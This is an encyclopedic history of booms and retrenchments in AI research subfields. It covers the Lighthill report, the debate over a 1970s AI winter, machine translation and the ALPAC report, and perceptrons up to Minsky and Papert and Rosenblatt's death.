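# Booms and retrenchments in AI research subfields, and what they cost

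## What counts as a boom and a retrenchment

Several subfields of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar history. Researchers make an ambitious promise, money and people arrive, the results fall short, and the subfield shrinks or settles for a smaller goal. This happened to machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s and to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following hand-written rules, in the 1980s. Early neural networks also rose and fell. The recent cases are smaller: research into mathematical guarantees that nobody can fool an image classifier with a slightly altered picture, two programmes on keeping advanced AI under human control, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

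A subfield is a group of researchers who share a problem, methods and places to publish. A boom is a rapid rise in a subfield's money, people or papers, justified by an ambitious promise. A retrenchment is a later fall in the subfield's resources, or a narrowing of what its researchers say they can achieve. Some retrenchments involve a revision of ambition, in which a researcher or group states publicly that a goal they or their subfield held is out of reach or no longer worth pursuing. An outsider's attack on a subfield does not count as a revision, however much damage it does.

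### Money, people and goals

A subfield can lose money, lose people or narrow its goal separately, though histories of AI tend to treat the three as one event. Many early AI researchers wanted programs that could reason about anything. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh recounts how researchers came to think during the late 1960s and 1970s that reasoning was of little use without a great deal of background knowledge. A group at Stanford turned to the much smaller goal of automating the work of specialists in narrow domains, and sponsors paid more for it. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts US federal spending on AI research at $106 million in 1984 and $274 million in 1988, and attributes the increase to the turn towards applied work. Funding can also fall while researchers stay as ambitious as they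 were, when a sponsor leaves for reasons of its own.

Grants are the most direct measure of money, but the total depends on which programmes are counted. The National Research Council reports federal spending on AI both with and without Strategic Computing, a large Defense Department programme that began in 1983. Spending fell from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988 if the programme is excluded, but rose from $257 million to $274 million if it is included, so only the figures that exclude it suggest that a retrenchment began in 1988.

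Paper counts can also mislead, because a subfield can publish more while its share of AI research shrinks. If it publishes 100 of the 1,000 AI papers that appear in one year and 200 of 4,000 five years later, its output has doubled but its share has halved, and a newcomer choosing what to work on probably cares more about the share. Papers also lag behind funding, because a project that loses its grant keeps publishing for a while. Changing labels make papers harder to count too. By the mid-2000s, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, many AI researchers called their work informatics, machine learning or analytics, partly because the new names helped them get funding. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss work published only under those names.

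Conference attendance and society membership are easy to count, but they include salespeople, job-hunters and curious outsiders as well as researchers. Staff numbers are good evidence for a single laboratory, which keeps a payroll, but poor evidence for a whole subfield, because people move in and out and may carry on the same work under another employer. Company revenue misses any technology that stops being a separate product, and the National Research Council found that most of AI's commercial successes by the 1990s were hidden inside larger software systems. AI-related patents in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, even though many firms selling AI products failed during that period. A change in the patent office's rules on algorithms accounts for some of the rise. No number measures a change in goals, so one has to compare what researchers wrote before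 and after it.

### Symbolic AI, neural networks and training

Symbolic AI is the research tradition that represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. A medical program might contain a rule that certain test results together point to a certain infection. A chess program contains the legal moves and a formula for scoring positions. Such programs usually solve problems by searching. They list the possible actions, then the actions possible after each of those, and so on until they reach the goal. If there are *b* choices at every step and the solution takes *d* steps, there are *b<sup>d</sup>* sequences to consider. Ten choices over ten steps make ten billion sequences, and two more steps make a trillion. Researchers tried to limit this growth, called the combinatorial explosion, by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which branches to try first. They also shrank the world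 the program dealt with, sometimes to a table-top with a few coloured blocks.

A neural network is a model made of simple connected units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*, multiplies each by a connection strength, or weight, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>* + *b*)

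The neurons are usually arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. An image classifier takes the brightness values of a picture as input and outputs a score for each possible label. The numbers that the neurons in between produce are the network's activations, or internal activity.

The network learns its weights from examples, in a process called training. It starts with random weights. The training program feeds in an example, uses an error function *L* to measure how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this, often many millions of times. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights, which their developers first train to predict the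 next piece of a text.

People can read a symbolic program's rules, but they also have to write them, and the program fails on cases the rules don't cover. A neural network doesn't need anyone to write rules, but its weights are a long list of numbers that don't explain anything by themselves, and a network that does well on its training examples can still fail on slightly different inputs.

Connectionism, the attempt to produce intelligence with neural networks, was prominent in the 1950s and then declined, partly through a dispute over the perceptron, a simple neural network. By the 1970s, "AI" in practice meant symbolic AI. Haigh found that the major textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s dealt entirely with symbolic methods, and one dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Any count of "AI" from those years therefore covers mostly symbolic AI, whereas today the label refers mainly to neural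 networks.

### The Lighthill report

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest across AI as a whole, not just one subfield. The phrase dates from a 1984 warning about the expert-systems boom. Historians agree that a winter began in the late 1980s, at least in the United States and Britain. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea. The usual account also applies the term to an earlier period, which Wikipedia dates from 1974 to 1980 and attributes to a critical report in Britain and to cuts by the US defence research agency, ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972).

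James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, wrote the British report. The Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, had asked him for an independent view of the field. He spent two months on it, or thirty-nine working days according to the expenses estimate cited in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020). The council published his report with four replies from specialists, and the volume (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) is known as the *Lighthill Report*.

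Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B was a "bridge" between them whose main activity was building robots, a term he stretched to cover programs that solved puzzles or conversed about blocks. He saw respectable progress in A and C, though much less than researchers had hoped, but he considered B a failure and thought AI had no unity as a field without it. His main technical explanation was that researchers had not faced up to the combinatorial explosion. He argued that programs worked only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem, and that even then the best chess programs played like a decent club amateur.

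Lighthill made one exception, for Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about blocks on a table, which had revived many researchers' hopes. He admired it but doubted that it would extend to a larger world. He was right about that. According to Haigh, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even with its blocks.

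AI researchers agreed with a good part of this. Lighthill wrote that most of them confessed to disappointment, and they were themselves coming to the conclusion that knowledge was needed. They disagreed with him about category B. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, was harsher. He pointed out in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. He also wrote, in a passage Agar quotes, that under Lighthill's categories "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

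The report was also less independent than it looked. Agar shows from the archives that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further, saying the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. The printed text makes no costed recommendations and leaves out everything Lighthill had written about particular British projects. An overview that now accompanies the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, with no major new initiative until 1982. But in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill maintained that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. Lighthill was hardly a neutral witness, but his letter suggests that some of the apparent judgment against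 AI was directed at Michie's laboratory.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

In the United States, ARPA paid for most AI research in the 1960s and asked few questions about it. Then, during the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the military to research with a direct military use. (The National Research Council dates the restriction to 1969 and Haigh to 1973.) The larger change came with George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002), Heilmeier demanded milestones and deliverables for every project, cut basic research in AI, and cut speech research drastically when it missed its targets. He also held the agency's total computing office budget flat. Basic research's share of that budget fell from about 60 percent at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent by fiscal year 1980.

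Writers disagree about the reason. Technology's Stories blames broken promises, and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on colleagues "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". Roland gives more weight to the political climate after Vietnam and to Heilmeier's conviction that DARPA existed to serve the military. Results did matter to some extent, since computer networking, which worked and was useful to the armed forces, did well under Heilmeier.

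In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the whole episode has been misread. He looks at people instead of grants. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had an AI special interest group, SIGART, whose membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241. Over the next five years, supposedly the depth of the winter, it almost tripled, to 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the decade in Google's database of printed books. Haigh thinks the period has a gloomy reputation because DARPA's changes hurt a few elite laboratories,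 and people from those laboratories gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

The membership figures are good evidence that interest did not collapse, but weaker evidence that AI was gaining ground within computing, because the whole field was growing fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science at the start of the 1970s and about six times as many, 15,121, in 1980–81, according to the figures in Haigh's later column. SIGART grew between five and six times from 1969 to 1978, roughly what one would expect if AI had kept its share of new graduates. The printed-books data are weaker still. The phrase stopped becoming more common in the mid-1960s, just when ARPA's funding was most generous. Since the data don't reflect the golden age, they could easily fail to reflect a winter too.

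None of this is evidence about money, on which the record is mixed. The National Research Council says that DARPA's funding of AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", but that demand for reports and tangible results grew. That remark concerns the office under Lawrence Roberts, who left in 1973, before Heilmeier arrived. In the later years, the office's budget was flat, according to Roland, so inflation reduced what it could buy each year, and the office moved away from basic research. Both changes describe the office's computing research as a whole, not AI alone. The clearest losers were particular subfields, including speech research and robotics. The National Research Council reports that Lighthill's criticisms led the Defense Department to set up its own review of AI, and that DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, a California institute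 that had committed itself heavily to the subject. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory had any such effect.

If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall across the whole of AI, the United States did not have one in the 1970s. It had a retrenchment in basic research at a few leading laboratories, and a sharper one in speech and robotics, while the number of people who considered themselves interested in AI rose. The case for a British winter is stronger, but it relies on the recollections of people who were involved rather than on counts of grants or posts. Haigh's figures provide little evidence either way about Britain, because they come from an American society and a database of books in English.

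## Machine translation and the 1966 ALPAC report

Machine translation boomed and retrenched earlier than most of AI. Research began after July 1949, when the mathematician Warren Weaver sent a memorandum on the idea to some two hundred acquaintances. In 1952 the subfield had about three full-time researchers and $10,000 a year, according to Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). By 1958 it had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and about $3 million, half of it spent in the United States. Most of the American money came from military and intelligence agencies that wanted to read Soviet science. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union produced about 780 million words of scientific and technical literature a year, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960).

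### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. The story made the front page of the New York Times. Léon Dostert, a former interpreter who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had arranged the demonstration with IBM. His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program.

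Dostert told reporters that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. Newspapers also credited him with forecasting that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The system the reporters had just seen had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately. John Hutchins (2004) reconstructs how it worked in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. The team had chosen just over sixty sentences in advance. Most, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes", were about organic chemistry, and about twenty were on other subjects.

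The program looked up each Russian word in its dictionary, splitting the word into a stem and an ending if necessary. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three numerical codes. The first code told the program which rule to apply, and the other two were there for the rules of neighbouring words to find. One of the sentences contained the word *ugla*, "of angle", which the program handled like this:

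1. It found the stem *ugl-*, with the equivalents "coal" and "angle", and the ending *-a*, with the equivalent "of".
2. The stem's first code, 121, called a rule that checks the second code of the next entry. If that code is 221 the program takes the first equivalent, and if it is 222 the second. The ending *-a* had 222, so the program chose "angle".
3. The ending's own first code, 131, called a rule that looks for the code 23 in the word before. The program didn't find it, so it printed "of" and moved it in front of the noun.

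The rules did not involve nouns, verbs or sentence structure. They looked only at adjacent items and chose between two equivalents at most. The test sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins thinks the chemistry rules had some generality, since the team could have added more substances to the dictionary. The journalists liked the other sentences best, but he thinks the team wrote the entries for those specially for the occasion.

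Other research groups were dismissive, and Georgetown did not receive a research grant until June 1956. By then Soviet researchers had a prototype, which seems to have helped Georgetown get the money. The grant was $100,000, including $65,000 from the CIA. The new team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, became the first full-time paid researcher in machine translation in 1951, at MIT, and organised the subfield's first conference the following year. In late 1958 he visited nearly all the major American groups. He reported to one of their sponsors, the US Office of Naval Research, in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* of February 1959, and published a longer survey in 1960. He concluded that fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning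 work as good as a qualified translator's with no human help, was an unreasonable aim.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). His example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a little boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. Suppose "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Every reader immediately picks the enclosure, and a translator must do the same, because most languages use different words for the two meanings.

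Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle such cases by looking at enough surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. Such a reader already knows that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. That fact isn't in the surrounding words, and no dictionary or program supplied it to the machine.

When Bar-Hillel made this argument, colleagues usually asked why one couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", because it would require a universal encyclopedia and the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might do the same, but he objected that nobody had a serious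 proposal for making it draw the right inferences in the right circumstances.

That reply doesn't fully support his conclusion. Bar-Hillel claimed in the main survey that the goal was unattainable "altogether". The example of the chairs shows only that nobody can store every fact as a list, and the lack of a proposal in 1960 was a good reason to expect no success soon but didn't rule out later success. He was more careful about practical consequences. He didn't know how often such sentences occurred, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a service that promised human quality would need a post-editor to check and correct the machine's output.

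He therefore wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation and build systems in which a machine and a post-editor shared the work. He thought the machine should offer alternatives when it could not settle on a translation. He opposed having it print only the most frequent translation of an ambiguous word, because the result would read smoothly, making mistakes hard to notice.

This revision of ambition came from inside the subfield, although Bar-Hillel was giving up other people's goal more than his own. He had already proposed in 1951 that people and machines work in partnership, as Hutchins (1995) notes in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*.

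It had no clear effect on funding. In June 1960 the House committee counted eleven American groups with federal support and reported that the director of the National Science Foundation wanted that support to continue. The totals below for the two largest sponsors come from the grants listed in *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a later government inquiry. The foundation's figures are by date of award and the Air Force's by fiscal year.

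| Year | National Science Foundation ($ million) | Air Force ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1960 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1961 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1962 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1963 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1964 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The Air Force cut its spending by more than half between 1960 and 1962, but spent more than ever in 1964. Much of its money may have gone to computer equipment, which would make the yearly totals fluctuate. The CIA's direct grants to Georgetown rose from about $180,000 in 1959 to $439,000 in 1960. If Bar-Hillel's argument affected funding at all, it probably did so slowly, through other researchers. The Harvard group shared his view that a partly automated system was worth having, and its leader, Anthony Oettinger, later sat on ALPAC.

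### What the committee measured

ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, first met in April 1964. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine-translation research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Its members included linguists, a psychologist, a computer scientist and two former machine-translation researchers, Oettinger and David Hays. The committee decided the sponsors' motive had been mostly practical, so it judged the work by whether it would make translation cheaper, faster or better.

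The committee first looked for an unmet need for translation and didn't find one. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation. The US Employment Service in Washington had around 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau, had 4,000 freelance translators under contract and gave work to about 300 in a typical month.

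To measure quality, the psychologist John Carroll took 144 sentences from each of three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated them for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The translations ranked in almost exactly the same order for accuracy, and eighteen raters who could read Russian gave similar results.

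The committee examined the speed of the Air Force's translation centre in Ohio, where post-editors corrected the output of an IBM machine. An average document took 109 days there, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. The computer itself was fast, and most of the delay came from editing, production and queues.

The Air Force's post-edited translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $40 for its own staff translators, $33 for outside contractors and about $22 for the Joint Publications Research Service. Raw machine output cost only $7.63, but it took longer to read. The committee expressed the saving *S* per thousand words as

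*S* = *C*<sub>H</sub> − *C*<sub>M</sub> − *WN*(*T*<sub>M</sub> − *T*<sub>H</sub>)

where *C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is a reader's hourly cost, *N* is the number of readers, and *T*<sub>M</sub> and *T*<sub>H</sub> are the hours each reader needs. With readers at $10 an hour, and reading times of 0.16 and 0.08 hours, the saving is $13.97 − $0.80*N*. Raw output is therefore cheaper for up to 17 readers and dearer from 18 upwards. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations.

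The answer depends heavily on the reading times. The committee assumed that raw output takes twice as long to read, a figure from Carroll's experiment, which timed people as they rated single sentences. Another study the committee cited found that readers of raw physics translations were only 21 percent slower, although they also understood less. With that figure, the break-even point rises to at least 65 readers. Human translation still costs less at 175 readers, but this assumes that all 175 copies are read.

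The evidence on post-editing was also mixed. Twenty-three translators translated one passage and post-edited a machine version of another, averaging 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. The four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when post-editing, and the four slowest produced 37 percent more. The body of the report summarized these results by saying that post-editing took as long as translation.

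The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended practical work on human translation, including machine aids such as automatic glossaries. In a German test, translators without such a glossary needed 66 percent more time on average. The committee also recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce later suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this, more than the average of about $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work. He suggested it because he feared that sponsors would read the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics too.

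### What happened to the research

ALPAC did far more measuring than Lighthill would in Britain a few years later, but it took a narrow view of an already limited brief. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that it considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, and ignored other languages and the needs of international business. He also objects that the committee printed recent machine translations beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones read better, even though the recent systems were translating a text they had not been prepared for. R. Ross Macdonald, who ran the Georgetown project, complained that the committee had not talked to his group or properly studied the places that used machine translation, such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where some scientists were content with unedited output because it came quickly.

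Hutchins nonetheless thinks the committee was right about the poor quality of machine translation and the value of translators' aids. He disputes its estimate that the government had spent $20 million on machine translation, and puts the real figure closer to $12 or $13 million. The committee's total included $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania, the committee's own expenses and probably a lot of computer equipment.

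Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years, but his list of projects suggests a more gradual decline. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had stopped in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC therefore completed a retrenchment that had begun at several universities while total spending was still rising. It also damaged the subfield's reputation, and he recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

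Work continued in Europe and Japan. Hutchins's *Machine translation over fifty years* (2001) describes how researchers turned to systems that needed human assistance and to tools for translators. This was close to what Bar-Hillel had wanted. A terminology database in Luxembourg that ALPAC had praised became a standard European reference. Peter Toma, who had left Georgetown in 1962, developed his system into Systran, a long-lived commercial product. According to Hutchins's concise history, *Machine Translation*, research revived in the 1980s with more elaborate rules and then moved to systems that learn from collections of text.

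The first successful systems of that kind were statistical. To translate a sentence *s*, a statistical system looks for the translation *t* that maximizes *P*(*t*) × *P*(*s* | *t*). Researchers estimate the first term, how likely *t* is as a sentence of the target language, from ordinary text. They estimate the second, how well *s* matches *t*, from existing human translations. Nobody has to write rules for choosing a word, but a system that uses only short runs of words can still get "pen" wrong.

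Neural networks took over in the 2010s. They can use the whole passage when choosing each word, and they learn from far more text. Today's large language models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, and they handle ordinary documents in the major languages well enough that many readers need no post-editor. Bar-Hillel had assumed that people would have to supply a machine's knowledge of the world explicitly, but these models learn enough of it from examples. However, they also produce the smooth text he warned about, in which a reader who doesn't know the original language can easily miss a mistake.

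## Perceptrons and early neural networks, 1957 to the 1990s

In the late 1950s, while machine-translation groups were writing dictionaries and rules, Frank Rosenblatt was designing a machine that learned from examples. Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, called it the perceptron and published his first report on it in 1957. The Office of Naval Research, which also sponsored Bar-Hillel's survey, funded the work and presented it to the press in Washington in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

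The demonstration was modest. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 and showed it 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field. It identified the correct side 97 times. As Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, the program told left from right by which part of the field was active and did not recognize squares as shapes. It could not have distinguished the squares from triangles of about the same size.

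Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had told them that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that the office welcomed the coverage because a government agency needs public support.

### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt's group then built the machine, the Mark I, which filled a room. It had a 20-by-20 grid of photocells, 512 "association units" and eight "response units". Each association unit took signals from up to 40 photocells and fired if their sum reached a threshold. These connections were fixed and random, because Rosenblatt believed the eye's connections to the brain were random too. Yuxi Liu defends him in the essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, because this was standard neuroscience at the time. Only the connections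 from association units to response units could change, and a small motor turned a dial to adjust the weight of each one. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, at a public demonstration in June 1960 the machine reportedly recognised the 26 letters of the alphabet after about 40 exposures to each.

A response unit is an ordinary neuron with inputs *v<sub>i</sub>* and weights *w<sub>i</sub>*. Its output *o* is 1 if the weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A trainer then supplies the right answer *t*, and each weight changes by

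Δ*w<sub>i</sub>* = *η*(*t* − *o*)*v<sub>i</sub>*

where *η* is the step size. If the answer was right, *t* − *o* is zero and nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the weights on its active inputs go up, and if it fired when it should have stayed silent, they go down. The unit can learn its threshold in the same way, as an extra weight on an input that is always on.

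Rosenblatt's main theoretical result, the perceptron convergence theorem, was that if some setting of the weights classifies all the examples correctly, this rule finds such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Mathematicians soon found a short proof. Suppose that a weight vector **w**\* of length 1 classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least *γ*, and that no input vector is longer than *R*. Each correction increases the overlap between the current weights and **w**\* by at least *ηγ*, so if the weights start at zero, the overlap is at least *kηγ* after *k* corrections. Because corrections happen only when the current weights are wrong, the length of the weights is at most *ηR*√*k* after *k* corrections. The overlap can't exceed the length, so *kγ* ≤ *R*√*k*, and *k* is at most (*R*/*γ*)².

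Even Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory and became the perceptron's best-known critic, admired Rosenblatt for guessing the theorem. But the theorem does not show whether the right weights exist for a given task, and the number of corrections can be enormous if the margin is tiny.

Two other groups worked along similar lines. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff devised a rule in 1960 that changes the weights in proportion to the error in the sum before the threshold turns that sum into a 0 or a 1. Their device, the adaline, was the size of a small suitcase. Widrow told Olazaran that he once took it to Cornell and used it to solve a small problem on which the room-sized Mark I had "a hell of a time". The other group was at SRI, the Californian institute that later suffered from the cuts to robotics. It began after Rosenblatt turned up uninvited in about 1959,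 looking for engineers who could make better adjustable weights. With money from the US Army, Charles Rosen and his colleagues built Minos, the largest neural network machine of the period.

### What one layer cannot do

The simplest task that defeats a single unit is "exclusive or", or XOR. The unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose it fires when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> exceeds *t*, where *t* is now the threshold. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

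| Input (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | *t* ≥ 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | *w*<sub>1</sub> > *t* |
| (0, 1) | yes | *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t* |
| (1, 1) | no | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. Plotted on a plane, the four inputs are the corners of a square. The unit can only divide them with a straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

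Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. With one active input, the sum is 1 and the output unit fires, while with two, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it doesn't.

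These limits were already known in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. Rosenblatt himself listed fifteen open problems in his 1962 book, including how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to separate a figure from its background. Earlier layers were hard to train because the learning rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, and the examples contain right answers only for the final output. Nobody knew how to work out what a hidden unit should have done.

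### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began studying perceptrons together in about 1963 and published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They wanted to influence funding. Papert later wrote that they were motivated partly by seeing money and effort "dissipated" on misleading attempts to put neural networks to practical use.

Minsky and Papert's results covered much more than XOR. They allowed a perceptron any number of association units but limited how much of the input each unit could examine. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of input points that any one unit examines, and asked how the order must grow with the size of the image. If the order stays constant, engineers can enlarge the machine easily, but if it grows with the image, the association units are doing the hard part of the task.

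One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. XOR is parity with two points. Minsky and Papert proved that for *N* points at least one association unit has to see all *N*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perceptron of order *k* computes parity. Shuffling the points doesn't change the parity, so one can average the perceptron's sum over every possible shuffle and still get the right answers.
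2. The averaged sum depends only on the number of active points, *m*. Because no unit sees more than *k* points, it is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*.
3. As *m* goes from 0 to *N*, parity alternates at every step, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold *N* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *N*.

The other famous task was connectedness, which means deciding whether all the active points belong to a single joined figure. The necessary order also grows without limit for this task as the grid grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to take input from many hundreds of points each.

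Minsky and Papert gave a simpler proof for perceptrons whose units each see only a small patch of the image. They drew four long figures that were identical except at their two ends. The first figure is unconnected. Changing either end makes it connected, but changing both leaves it unconnected, so the two ends play the same role as the two inputs in the XOR proof. Changing either end alone must raise the perceptron's sum enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". Because no patch includes both ends, changing both raises the sum even more, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes".

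An ordinary computer program can easily check whether a set of active points is connected. It starts at one active point, marks the neighbouring active points, then their active neighbours, and finally checks whether any active points are still unmarked. Minsky and Papert were surprised by how little memory a serial computer needed for this.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* that people can't judge parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and readers could hardly tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover was connected. That is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it does little to defend its use as a technology. Widrow objected that Minsky and Papert had defined perceptrons so narrowly that they could prove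 them useless, when his group had been working on more sophisticated networks.

Minsky and Papert's theorems apply only to machines in which just the last layer learns. They wrote that their "intuitive judgement" about networks with several trainable layers was "that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks. Many readers nevertheless thought this judgement had been proved. Papert wrote in 1988 that AI researchers had appropriated the work as proof "that neural nets were universally bad".

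### Where the researchers went

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main groups had left neural network research several years before *Perceptrons* appeared, although the book is usually said to have ended the research.

Widrow's group spent the early 1960s looking for a way to train networks with more than one layer. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Their rule for training a single layer worked very well in adaptive antennas, which learn to ignore a jamming signal, and by about 1966 the group had turned to those. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used such methods in modems and to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Widrow's group also changed what "adaline" stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element".

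By the mid-1960s, Rosen's group at SRI was running out of research money and had failed to train a second layer. Nils Nilsson, its leading theorist, thought they had gone about as far as they could. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen said it took up to two years to sell the project to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. SRI gave up neural networks for Shakey, although Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* describes the robot as an early neural network success. Neither group publicly revised its ambitions before moving on to other work.

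Only Rosenblatt stayed, and in his last years he was working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak, named Tobermory after a talking cat in a short story. He was also testing whether memories could pass from one rat to another, and thinking about how to detect planets around other stars. He died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his forty-third birthday, two years after the book came out. The subfield lost its main advocate, and nobody can know how far he would have got in answering the book.

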